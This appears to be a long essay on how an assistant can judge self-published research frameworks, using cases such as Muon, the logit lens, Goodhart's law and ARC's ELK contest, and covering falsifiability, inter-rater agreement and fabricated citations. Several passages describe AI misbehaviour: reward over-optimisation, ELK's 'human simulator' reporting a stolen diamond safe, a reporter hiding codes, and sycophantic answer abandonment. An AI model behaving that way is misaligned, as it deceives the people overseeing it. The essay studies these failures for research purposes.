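Keller Jordan and several collaborators released the optimiser Muon in 2024 as code and a blog post, without a journal or conference paper. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Adam had been the standard one for about a decade. Researchers kept proposing replacements, but most ended up in what one mathematician called a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses" (Simons Foundation, *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient*, 2026).

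Muon keeps a layer's parameters in their original grid, or matrix, whereas Adam treats them as one long list. Let *G* be the change that ordinary training would make to the matrix. Any matrix can be factored as *G* = *USV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* hold directions and *S* holds the size of the change in each direction. Muon drops *S* and applies approximately *UV*ᵀ, so the change is no longer concentrated in a few directions. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Muon* that models learned over 30% more efficiently from each training example, with less than 3% extra running time.

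Readers could run the code or look at a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Muon set a record there in October 2024. Jordan argued that such a record is better evidence than the usual optimiser paper, in which researchers often compare their method with a badly tuned version of Adam. Muon takes longer per step than Adam, so anyone who could tune Adam to learn as much per step could break the record by switching back to it. Seven people set the next twelve records, all using Muon.

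The contest tested Muon only on small models, and Jordan listed whether it would work on large ones as an open question. *MuonAll* (2025) describes the study that largely answered it, in which researchers used Muon to train a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By 2026 DeepSeek was using Muon for most parts of its V4 models, and the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), cites Jordan's work. A variant of Muon has also done well in GLM 5 and Kimi-K3, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

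Researchers still disagree about why Muon works. The usual explanation is geometric, but Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) built Kaon, an optimiser with no coherent geometric structure, and it performed as well as Muon. When a framework offers both a method and an explanation, an assistant can therefore believe that the method works without believing the explanation.

Jordan and his collaborators bypassed the usual venues, but they were not new to the field. The same contest has been open to people with much less standing. In the comments on *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the person behind most of that improvement wrote that they had been looking at language models for only six months, in their free time, and did not consider themselves an expert.

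Hobbyists also helped extend the length of text that language models can handle. Many models mark a word's position by rotating parts of its internal representation, some quickly and some slowly, through angles that grow with the position. A model trained only on short texts does badly when a longer text produces angles outside the range used in training. In 2023 a blogger known as kaiokendev proposed dividing every position by *L*′/*L*, where *L* is the number of tokens the model can handle and *L*′ is the number the user wants, which keeps all the angles within that range. This makes neighbouring words harder to tell apart. Another hobbyist, bloc97, posted a remedy on Reddit that slows the slow rotations but leaves the fast ones almost unchanged.

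Anyone with an open model could try this the same day by changing a setting or two and measuring how well the model predicted long texts. EleutherAI, a research group, found that bloc97's method beat simple squeezing on longer texts without retraining, but that the overall comparison was mixed. Within months, *YaRN* (2023) described both hobbyists' methods alongside academic work and improved on them. *LongRoPE2* (2025), a paper at a leading machine-learning conference, lists the author of bloc97's method as "LocalLLaMA", the name of the Reddit forum.

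### An observation that held only in part

The logit lens is closer to alignment because it is a tool for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, described it on LessWrong in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. A language model processes text in layers and converts only the last layer's output into probabilities for the next word. When nostalgebraist applied the same conversion to GPT-2's earlier layers, the resulting probabilities made intuitive sense. The early layers seemed to produce a rough prediction that later layers refined.

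The post included a code notebook that let readers immediately confirm that the pattern existed in GPT-2, but not that it existed in other models or revealed how they work. nostalgebraist tried more models in 2021. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) later reported that the method failed to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that its outputs were hard to interpret even where it seemed to work. The researchers proposed a more reliable version, the tuned lens. The 2020 post was therefore useful as a tool, but not reliable as a general account of language models.

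The five cases differ more in how long recognition took than in how easy the first check was.

| Work | What a reader could check on the first day | Time to recognition | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royen's proof | A few pages of standard mathematics | 16 months or more | A clearer account by other mathematicians |
| Price's proof | A correct but badly written argument | Days | Expert readers and a computer check |
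| Muon | Code and a public speed record | About a year | Later records, then large training runs |
| Longer context | A small change to an open model | Months | Tests by other users and researchers |
| Logit lens | A notebook showing the pattern in GPT-2 | Up to three years | Tests on other models, which also showed its limits |

An easy check helps only if someone does it. Royen's proof was among the easiest to check and one of the slowest to win acceptance, because the people who could have read it judged it by where and how it appeared.

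Several of these authors were skilled but had little standing in their field. Royen had spent his career on the formulas that his proof needed, while a mathematician who had tried the problem for decades said that he himself "didn't have the formulas". Price's case is different because GPT-5.4 Pro supplied most of the mathematical skill. Authors may soon commonly post sound results that they could not have produced or checked alone, and an author's expertise will then be less useful to an assistant judging the work.

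### A concept that took five years to test

Conceptual work rarely comes with anything a reader can run, but other researchers eventually found a way to test part of Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a LessWrong post from December 2017. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen. In one, a correlation that holds for ordinary cases breaks down at the extremes. For example, tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record had a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

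A reader in 2017 could tell from the post whether the four mechanisms were distinct and whether the examples fitted, but not whether the mechanisms would appear in a trained AI system or how much damage they would do.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, found a way to measure the damage in 2022. Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings. To find out when this goes wrong, the researchers needed to compare the imitation with the real thing, but collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive. They therefore let one large reward model stand in for the humans, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised language models against the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When the language model generated many answers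 and kept the one that an imitation liked best, the large model's score was close to

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the selection had moved the answers from the original model's, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. At small *d* the first term dominates and more optimisation helps. Past *d* = *α*/(2*β*), it does harm.

Gao and his colleagues discussed their curves in terms of Garrabrant's four mechanisms. The experiment showed that one concern behind the taxonomy was real and measured it, but did not show that four is the right number of mechanisms. It also relied on an artificial substitute for human judgement, which may not behave as people do.

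An assistant asked about the post in 2017 would have been right to reserve judgment on any claim about trained systems. It could still have told the user that the distinctions were clear and that someone might be able to turn them into an experiment. Many conceptual proposals concern a quantity for which no one has yet found a suitable proxy, and some may never get one. A lack of tests is therefore much weaker evidence against a concept than against a claim that a prompt reduces deception, which its author could have tested in an afternoon.

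### Survivorship bias

Every case above is here because it succeeded, so the cases cannot show how often outsiders are right. Drawing conclusions only from visible successes is called survivorship bias, and it also distorts the picture of what sound work looks like.

Suppose that 50 sound frameworks exist, of which 10 are easy to check and 40 are not, and that readers eventually recognise 9 of the 10 but only 4 of the 40. Someone who studied just the 13 recognised frameworks would find that 69% were easy to check, although only 20% of all the sound frameworks were. They would miss the other 37 sound frameworks and all the unsound ones, so they could not tell whether there were a hundred unsound frameworks or a hundred thousand.

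The Erdős problem is an unusually good example because people noticed the reporting bias and tried to correct for it. A participant in the discussion on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196* pointed out that users were running AI models on these problems thousands of times and reporting little besides the successes, so GPT-5.4 Pro might simply have been lucky. The participant suggested running it on the same problem again, without internet access, and committing in advance to report the results either way. Arb Research, a consultancy, then shared ten runs in which it had asked the model not to search the internet. Eight produced claimed proofs, so luck was not the main explanation for the model's success on this problem.

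The ten runs don't measure how the model does on other problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, with the same budget of $300 per problem for each system. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. The chosen problems were among the more interesting and difficult ones, so 3% is not a success rate for AI mathematics in general, but it does account for failures. Nobody has measured what share of self-published alignment frameworks turn out to be sound. An assistant needs that base rate before it can put a probability on a framework, and it can't get one from a list of famous outsiders.

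### What wrongful dismissal costs

Royen did not much mind being ignored. He was retired, and he told Quanta Magazine that he was used to it and had no need of contacts. An author at the start of a career has more to lose, since recognition can lead to a job, collaborators or funding. Jordan now works at OpenAI. Someone whose sound work gets no response may also stop posting, and the field then loses their later work, though this loss is hard to measure.

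Overlooking sound work also harms other researchers. Anyone still trying to prove the Gaussian correlation inequality after August 2014 was working on a solved problem. They also lacked a result they could have built on, which now allows exact calculations about the random paths of particles in a fluid.

The Erdős proof better shows how much can follow from one result. Alexeev and colleagues used its method to prove a second conjecture from 1966, a corrected version of another that specialists regarded as central to the area, and, more briefly than before, a conjecture that Lichtman had already settled. Another researcher, also working with GPT-5.4, used similar methods to answer a separate question of Erdős's. These results would have been delayed if Barreto had dismissed Price's message as machine-written nonsense.

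Overlooking sound work probably does more harm in a young field such as alignment. Its researchers are still settling on basic terms and tools, so an early definition, good or bad, can shape much of the later work. This is a reason to check early proposals carefully, but not a reason to believe them more readily.

### The case for ignoring most of it

Many researchers would reply that they cannot read everything, and that sound ideas usually turn up again. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, told Castelvecchi that AI models can produce something convincing whose mistakes take a long time to find. In hindsight, Klartag was mistaken to put Royen's proof aside, but he had three supposed proofs of a conjecture with a long history of false ones, and the one he checked was wrong. Reading every such paper to the end would leave a researcher little time for research.

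There is also good evidence that ignored ideas resurface. According to *YaRN*, kaiokendev and a group of researchers proposed the squeezing method at about the same time, so a reader who ignored the blog would soon have seen the method in a paper. And since most of Arb Research's runs produced a claimed proof, someone else would probably have solved the Erdős problem before long.

But rediscovery can be slow. Jordan's write-up of Muon credits researchers who had applied a similar idea to neural networks in 2015, nine years earlier, without the refinements that made it practical. Specialists worked on the Gaussian correlation inequality for more than half a century without proving it, and there is little reason to think another proof was about to appear in 2014. Rediscovery is quick when many people, or many copies of an AI model, are working on the same well-defined question. Few alignment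 frameworks address such a question, and if the author also invented the question, perhaps nobody else is working on it.

The argument from scarce attention also applies less to an assistant than to Klartag. A user has already chosen the document and asked about it, and reading the rest takes the assistant a few minutes. Attention becomes scarce again when the assistant recommends that the user spend a week on an experiment or send the framework to a specialist. It then matters whether the assistant has found a specific claim worth that time, since a busy specialist is much more likely to look at one claim than at a whole framework.

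## Finding the definitions and the testable claims

An assistant has to examine the parts of a framework separately to find a claim that a specialist would look at. A framework can read well and still contain nothing that anyone could check. *PseudoBench* includes a five-point scale for how closely a pseudoscientific paper connects its definitions, assumptions, mechanism, model, results and conclusion. Papers at the top of the scale make their central claim appear "systematically theorized, empirically validated, and conclusively supported". The claims were all absurd, so a smooth argument from definitions to conclusion showed only that the AI agent could write one.

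### Listing the claims

The assistant can start by writing out each claim as a separate sentence and marking it as empirical, formal, conceptual or normative. It then underlines the terms that the argument depends on and asks how two strangers would agree that each term applies. Here is an invented passage in a style common among self-published frameworks:

> Alignment is coherence with human intent. Coherence follows the law *C* = *IE*/*D*, where *I* is clarity of intent, *E* is ethical resonance and *D* is drift. A coherent model cannot deceive. Our system prompt raises coherence with human intent, so every laboratory should adopt it.

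A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The passage contains five claims.

| Claim | Kind | Key terms | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is coherence with human intent | Conceptual | coherence, intent | The definition sorts clear cases correctly |
| *C* = *IE*/*D* | Empirical, despite the notation | *I*, *E*, *D* | A way to measure each quantity, and data that fit |
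| A coherent model cannot deceive | Unclear | coherent, deceive | Depends on the definition of "coherent" |
| The prompt raises coherence | Empirical | raises, coherence | A comparison with another prompt |
| Every laboratory should adopt it | Normative | should | The previous claim, and a judgement that the benefits outweigh the costs |

The author states the second claim as an equation but does not derive it from anything. The equation is a guess about how three quantities combine, so only measurements could support it. The third claim depends on how the author defines coherence. If a model counts as coherent only when it does not deceive, the claim is true by definition and is no evidence about whether any actual model deceives. If the author measures coherence in some other way, the claim is empirical and very strong, because a single coherent model that deceived someone would refute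 it.

Most of the passage depends on what "coherence" means, so an assistant with limited time should look for the definition first.

### Whether two strangers would agree

An operational definition states how to measure something or how to decide whether a term applies. A reader can test whether a framework's written definition of "coherent" is operational by imagining two people who have never met the author using it to label the same 100 model outputs independently.

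Their raw agreement can mislead. Suppose that each person calls 90 of the 100 outputs coherent and that they give the same label to 84. That sounds impressive, but two people who each handed out 90 "coherent" labels at random would agree on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A standard statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11.

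A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two people have learned very little from the definition. An assistant can try an easier version of this test by having several models apply the definition separately, although copies of one model have the same tendencies and so aren't very independent.

A definition needs more than agreement about how to apply it. Two strangers would agree about which outputs have more than fifty words, but nobody would accept length as a definition of coherence. A term can be useful before anyone can measure it, since people could tell hot from cold long before they had thermometers. But without a measurement, the author cannot yet claim to have raised or lowered what the term describes by any amount.

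### Common failures

Authors often let a key term change its meaning partway through. The invented passage defines coherence as agreement with human intent. Suppose that twenty pages later, the author's evidence of coherence is that the model gave the same answer to a question ten times in a row. That shows consistency, which a model that always refused to help would also have. The meaning of "intent" can shift too, between what users typed, what they wanted, and what they would want after thinking about it. The assistant can catch these shifts by replacing the term with its definition wherever it appears and checking which sentences become false or stop making sense.

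A formula such as *C* = *IE*/*D* can give any value of *C* if its author doesn't say how to measure *I*, *E* and *D*. Asking people to rate each quantity from 1 to 10 doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two models have the same drift, but one is rated 2 for clarity and 9 for resonance, and the other is rated 4 for both. The first has the higher product, 18 against 16. If the same people use a scale from 0 to 9 instead, every rating drops by one, the products become 8 and 9, and the second model ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends on an arbitrary choice to start the scale at 0 or 1. By contrast, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted a formula to over-optimised language models, they could calculate the distance *d* for every set of answers and estimate the constants from data.

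Other authors treat a metaphor as a mechanism. In physics, resonance is a strong response to a push at the right frequency, and an engineer who knows a bridge's natural frequency can predict when it will shake. "Ethical resonance" specifies no frequency from which to make such a prediction. The assistant can ask what oscillates, or which step in training or running the model the word describes. If deleting the metaphor would leave every prediction unchanged, the assistant can disregard the word, but not the whole document on that basis, because metaphors can still help people think of mechanisms.

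A claim that fits every outcome is the hardest failure to notice, because it always seems to be confirmed. Suppose the prompt fails, and the author explains that hidden drift must have been high. If the only sign of hidden drift is that the prompt failed, then success and failure both confirm the framework. An assistant can check for this by imagining the opposite result and working out how the author could explain it.

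### Turning a slogan into a prediction

The claim in the passage most worth making testable is that the prompt "raises coherence with human intent," which nobody can test as written. Users presumably want a model to keep a correct answer when they object without a good reason. Dropping the answer is a form of sycophancy, and it is easy to count. The assistant could restate the claim to say that the model is less likely to abandon a correct answer after such an objection with the framework's system prompt than with a control prompt of equal length.

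To test this, a researcher could collect 1,000 factual questions that the model answers correctly with either prompt, and assign 500 at random to each. After each answer, a simulated user replies that it is wrong, and the researcher records whether the model gives it up. Suppose that the model abandons 150 of 500 correct answers with the control prompt and 100 of 500 with the framework's prompt, or 30% and 20%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance from one such experiment to the next, is

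√(0.30 × 0.70 / 500 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 500) ≈ 0.027.

The difference of 0.10 is about 3.7 standard errors. If the two prompts had the same true rate, a gap at least this large would appear in roughly one experiment in 4,000. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 5 to 15 percentage points, so the experiment gives much stronger evidence that the prompt helps than it does for a reduction of exactly ten points.

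The researcher should decide before the test what would count against the claim. An equal or higher rate with the framework's prompt would count against it, but how strongly depends on the number of questions. If the rate were 30% without the prompt and 29% with it, the confidence interval would run from about 5 points worse to 7 points better. That would be strong evidence against a ten-point reduction but would not rule out a small one. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

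The control matters because almost any long set of instructions can change a model's behaviour. Suppose the author had compared the framework's prompt with no prompt and got the same 20% and 30%. An equally long prompt that told the model in ordinary words to stand by correct answers might also have brought the rate down to 20%. In that case, the framework's prompt would still work, but its theory of coherence would have added nothing. A careful researcher would also include a control made of irrelevant text, to test whether the length of the prompt alone makes a difference.

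A lower rate could also be a bad sign, because a model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on this test and be dreadful to work with. The researcher should therefore run a companion test on questions the model first got wrong, and have the user correctly point out the mistake. The framework's prompt has made the model stubborn if it also makes the model less likely to give up wrong answers.

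When the assistant restates a vague, broad claim as a clear, narrow one, the result may be something the author never had in mind. The assistant should say that the restatement is its own, or the user may credit the author with a precision that the document lacks. The author may also reply that coherence means something else, which is reasonable if they then name something else to measure. Often they will not have to invent a test. Researchers at Anthropic point out that many alignment failures already have public benchmarks, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules).

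### Why no single criterion is enough

The habit of asking what would count against a claim owes much to the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed in the 1930s that a theory is scientific if its supporters are prepared to specify in advance an observation that would falsify it. This criterion doesn't test whether a theory is true. In his 1973 talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos explained that a theory could meet the criterion without any evidence in its favour, and fail it even if all the available evidence supported the theory.

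Most philosophers who work on the question now think this criterion fails, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*. One problem is that pseudosciences can meet it. Astrology and homeopathy both make falsifiable predictions, as a commentary carried by the public broadcaster WOSU (2017) pointed out. Scorzato (2016), in *Science and Illusions*, adds that authors can easily attach a few testable predictions to any theory, and can always rescue the theory from a failed prediction by adding an assumption. The invented framework could include the prediction that a model prompted in English will usually reply in English. Anyone could test that, but it has no bearing on coherence. An assistant should therefore ask which of the framework's main claims a failed prediction would weaken.

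Lakatos thought that Popper's criterion also excludes too much, because good scientists don't abandon a theory whenever an observation contradicts it. When a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian checks for distortion by the atmosphere, or calculates where an undiscovered planet would have to be to explain the deviation. Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of central ideas, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. In a progressive programme, the theory leads people to new facts. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return decades later, and it did. In a degenerating programme, supporters adjust the belt only to explain what has already happened. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose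 supporters had explained each failed prediction after the event.

This is useful for frameworks that have gone through several versions, because the assistant can compare them and see what the author changed after a poor result. In the example above, an author who learned that the prompt had made the model stubborn might reply that it works only when the model can look up the answer. If they then predict that the stubbornness will disappear once the model has a search tool, that is a new claim people can test. Merely adding that the prompt requires "adequate grounding" would protect the framework from the poor result without predicting anything.

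Lakatos also asked critics to be lenient with new programmes, since they "may take decades before they get off the ground". A three-month-old framework should not lose much credit for having no successful predictions yet. But he set no deadline, so someone with a hopeless framework can always ask for more time. An assistant can give a framework time to make successful predictions and still be strict about what its author claims to have shown already.

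Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, went further and argued that no criterion separates science from pseudoscience. He thought a good criterion would have to match most people's judgement of clear cases, show that scientific beliefs have better support than others, and be precise enough to apply. Aristotle's criterion was certainty, which philosophers gave up in the nineteenth century once they accepted that any scientific theory might need correcting. Their successors appealed to the scientific method but couldn't agree on what it was. Laudan concluded that people should drop the label "pseudoscience" and ask how well the evidence supports each claim.

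Some philosophers still defend the distinction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* describes attempts to draw it without a strict definition. Hansson (2025) observes there that people agree much more about particular cases than about general criteria. An assistant doesn't need to settle the matter, because a user deciding whether to put the prompt in a product gains much more from hearing that nobody has tested it than from hearing whether the framework is science.

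### Philosophy as a computed score

Samsonau (2026), in *sciwrite-lint*, tried to turn ideas like these into checks that a small language model can run on any paper. The model labels each claim by its type, specificity, testability, support and scope. The software then calculates five numbers, each named after a philosopher:

- Popper: the share of claims that are specific and falsifiable. "Performance improves" does worse than a stated gain on a named dataset.
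- Lakatos: new predictions compared with adjustments made to fit known results.
- Philip Kitcher: whether the paper's references connect separate research communities.
- Laudan: the problems that the authors claim to have solved, compared with the limitations they admit.
- Deborah Mayo: how severe the tests are, judged by strong comparisons and attention to other explanations.

The SciLint Score combines the average of the five with the software's separate check of references and internal consistency.

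Before trying the five numbers on 20 papers, most of them famous, Samsonau wrote down 38 expectations about which of two papers should score higher. The scores matched 30 of them (79%). This is a generous estimate of how well the method works, because he chose the expectations himself and used the same papers to improve the model's instructions.

A 2023 paper on LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor that other laboratories could not confirm, scored 0.281. That was slightly above the 0.278 for the RECOVERY trial, a large British study that identified a life-saving treatment for Covid-19. Without a special penalty for authors who make bold claims and admit no limitations, the LK-99 paper would have scored 0.47. It scored 0.83 for severe testing, compared with RECOVERY's 0.31. Samsonau suspects that the model doesn't detect the strengths of clinical trials. A 2010 economics paper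 by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which later became notorious for a spreadsheet error, ranked second among the 20.

The model has only the authors' descriptions of their tests, so it cannot distinguish a severe test from a well-described one. An author could raise a worthless framework's score by adding exact figures and a paragraph on limitations, and any AI system would write both on request. The model was also unreliable at judging testability. It sometimes classed statements that are true by definition as falsifiable, and would probably do the same with "a coherent model cannot deceive". A stronger model may label claims better, but it will still rely on the authors' account. The five ideas are therefore more useful to an assistant as questions to ask about a document than as a score to report.

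### Good work that makes no new predictions

Some researchers object that a demand for testable hypotheses rules out much of ordinary science. People do science when they build instruments, collect observations without a hypothesis, or find a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the current one. Charles Darwin's theory was valuable from the start because it explained so much that naturalists already knew. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby helped develop the idea of the black box, a system studied only through its inputs and outputs. No experiment could refute that idea, but people in many fields have found it useful. Testable claims can also be worthless to science, even when they are new, precise and easy to check, such as "There are twenty people in this classroom."

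People who advise amateur researchers accept that some good ideas make no new predictions, but they expect anyone who has fallen for a bad idea to assume that it is one of these exceptions. Many supposed breakthroughs are descriptions too loose to produce predictions, and their authors have never considered whether they make any. An author with a real exception should at least have thought about whether the idea predicts anything that existing theories don't.

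That is a good reason to give authors a simple rule, but an assistant reading a document can use a more complicated one. It can credit an author for explaining known facts if the explanation covers many facts with few assumptions and could not have explained the opposite facts equally well. Darwin's theory meets this standard, and he wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that it would break down if someone found a complex organ that could not have formed through many small changes. Ashby's black box is a method rather than a claim about the world, so the assistant can judge it by what people have done with it. Neither case applies to the invented framework, because its author claims that a prompt has an effect and could have measured it.

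### Testing concepts by counterexample

Some alignment problems have no good benchmark. Researchers at Anthropic contrast deception with the harder task of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center studied this problem with thought experiments. Thought experiments also work on many conceptual claims in self-published frameworks.

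"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and chooses a series that ends with a video people like. A series that swaps the diamond for a fake would also produce a good video. The part of the system that makes the predictions must in some sense contain information about the swap, or it could not have predicted the video correctly. The aim is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" honestly.

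The researchers treat the problem as a game between a builder, who proposes a method, and a breaker, who looks for a case where it would fail. A round might go like this:

1. The builder suggests training the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also be honest in hard ones.
2. The breaker specifies a possible world, including how the predictor and the humans reason.
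3. The builder describes the reporter they hope to get. This "direct translator" puts what the predictor knows into human terms.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that could emerge instead. This "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's case is inconsistent, or that training would not produce the bad reporter after all.

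The honest reporter and the human simulator both answer every easy question correctly, so nothing in the training favours the honest one. In a hard case, the human simulator reports that a stolen diamond is safe, so the builder needs a new method. One suggestion was to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and label the results, since the operator would know about tricks the observers missed. The breaker replied with a reporter that reasons as well as possible using everything humans understand. It would match the operator's labels but still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

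The breaker's case can be unlikely, but it must be clear, meaning that the model understands the question, knows the right answer and gives one that is plainly wrong. Christiano and colleagues set aside cases where people could argue about whether the model had made a mistake. They allowed both players to leave out details only if they could supply them when challenged.

An assistant can use the same approach on a definition. Suppose a framework's author calls a model honest if human evaluators judge its answers to be true. The human simulator satisfies this definition while telling people that a stolen diamond is safe, so the definition must be wrong or incomplete. The assistant should then try to repair it on the author's behalf. Adding "and the answers match what the model knows" fixes the problem, though it raises the difficult question of how to find out what a model knows. Adding "except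 in cases involving diamonds" only removes this counterexample, and the definition would still fail in similar cases.

### What won ARC's contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited anyone to submit a method for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the known counterexamples and offered $5,000 for any proposal that handled all of them, even if ARC could find a new one. A proposal could earn $50,000 if it offered a promising idea that ARC had not considered, or if finding a counterexample to it took a new insight.

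ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. About one proposal in six won a prize, and none won the full $50,000. ARC had a counterexample to each main family of winning ideas, including these four:

| Idea | Why it might favour honesty | How it could fail |
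|---|---|---|
| Reward the reporter when its answers help another AI | True answers carry useful information in a simple form | The reporter hides a code in details that people cannot check |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | The human simulator switches abruptly once tampering becomes invisible | The predictor's internal state may itself change abruptly, as a sentence does when someone inserts "not" |
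| Penalise the reporter for using many parts of the predictor | Honest answers may need different information from guesses about human beliefs | It may take fewer parts to work out what people will believe than what is true |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A reporter that starts out honest needs only small updates to stay honest | A predictor may develop a new way of modelling the world, for which simulating humans is easier to learn |

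A prize therefore meant that the judges had to think of a new objection to the proposal, not that the method worked. Several people suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. A reporter could get around this by picking at random among the possibilities that fit the video. That counterexample was already on ARC's list, so the best of these proposals got only an honourable mention. An assistant can judge a conceptual framework the same way, by checking whether the standard objections to similar ideas already defeat it.

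The contest was also fairly open to newcomers. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave a total of $70,000 to eight of them. One award recipient wrote in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Prizes for ELK proposals* that they had been on the forum for about a month. These success rates don't carry over to self-published frameworks in general, because entrants had a detailed report to study, a list of objections to answer, and the option of emailing an outline to the judges for feedback. Someone who uploads a framework to Zenodo usually has none of these.

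ARC warned against reading much into a failure to win. The judges thought some proposals without prizes had interesting ideas, and they admitted their standards had shifted during the contest. They had also told entrants that a broad idea was acceptable if it came with one specific version the judges could fully understand. An assistant can look for a specific version in a framework too. If the author describes a general principle but never applies it to a particular model and task, the framework may not be definite enough to test.

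Counterexamples of this kind show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues accepted this limit deliberately, because they feared that a method that works on today's systems might suddenly stop working on more capable ones, with little time left to find another. They also expected simple imagined cases to be quicker to study than real models. But many useful methods fail in some possible case, so the assistant has to notice how strong the author's claim is. If the claim is that a coherent model cannot deceive, one clear and possible case of a coherent deceiver refutes it. If the claim is that a prompt makes deception rarer, the same case does not refute it, and testing it requires measuring how often models deceive with and without the prompt.

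## Checking references, novelty, proofs and experiments

An assistant should begin with the checks that take the least time and money, because most users who ask whether a framework is any good don't have in mind as much work as measuring how often a model deceives. It can look up the references in minutes and search for earlier work in perhaps an hour. Getting a computer to check a proof takes longer, and an experiment can cost anywhere from a few dollars for a new prompt to over $100,000 for some machine-learning papers. Checking references and earlier work mostly reveals carelessness or missing credit. The proofs and experiments usually determine whether the framework's main claims hold up.

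### Whether the references exist

Language models sometimes invent references, and authors who use them don't always notice. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often invented references appear in papers, using 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, SSRN, bioRxiv and PubMed Central. The researchers searched for each title in three large databases. Because some real works never turn up in such a search, they took the share of unmatched titles before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess as fabricated.

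By August 2025, the share of references that were fabricated had reached 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Most of the affected papers had only a few, scattered among real ones. The rate was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, but 78.8% of fabricated references still got past the moderators. When Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints through peer review into journals, 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one fabricated reference at three leading conferences on language technology.

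An assistant can run a reference checker, but current ones raise many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports a test of five checkers on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. The most lenient flagged 20 good references and missed 15 faulty ones. False alarms matter even more when fabrication is rare. About 4 in 1,000 references on arXiv are fabricated. With RefChecker's error rates, an assistant checking 1,000 of these references would catch nearly all 4 but also flag about 500 real ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

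When a reference is flagged, the assistant should therefore look for the document itself. A search result is not enough, because Google Scholar increasingly contains entries for works that exist only in other papers' reference lists. The assistant also has to distinguish an invented work from a real one cited with the wrong year or a garbled author list. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports a study that classed 66 of 100 bad references in papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as total fabrications. The other 34 presumably contained something real, so a reader might still find the intended work.

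Thomas Dietterich, announcing arXiv's ban for unchecked AI output, said such carelessness "means we can't trust anything in the paper", Times Higher Education reported. That rule is sensible for a server that receives tens of thousands of submissions a month, because its moderators cannot investigate each one. An assistant with one document can judge its claims separately. If a fabricated reference is the only support for the claim that a method reduces deception, that claim is now unsupported. If the reference is attached to a sentence about the history of AI, it doesn't affect whether the theorem in the next chapter is sound, though it gives the assistant reason to check the author's other statements more carefully.

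### Whether they support the sentence

A reference can be real and still not support the sentence it follows. Zhao and colleagues think this is more common than fabrication and much harder to detect automatically. The assistant can easily check a single sentence by opening the cited work, finding the passage closest to the author's claim, and comparing the two. It should look for places where the framework's author has generalized a result on one small model to all models, or presented a speculation as a finding.

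Doing this for every reference would be slow, and many references only acknowledge earlier work, so the assistant can start with the ones that the main claims depend on. Accurate references show only that the author reported other people's work fairly. An author can describe the literature on deception accurately and still propose a prompt that has no effect.

### Looking for earlier work

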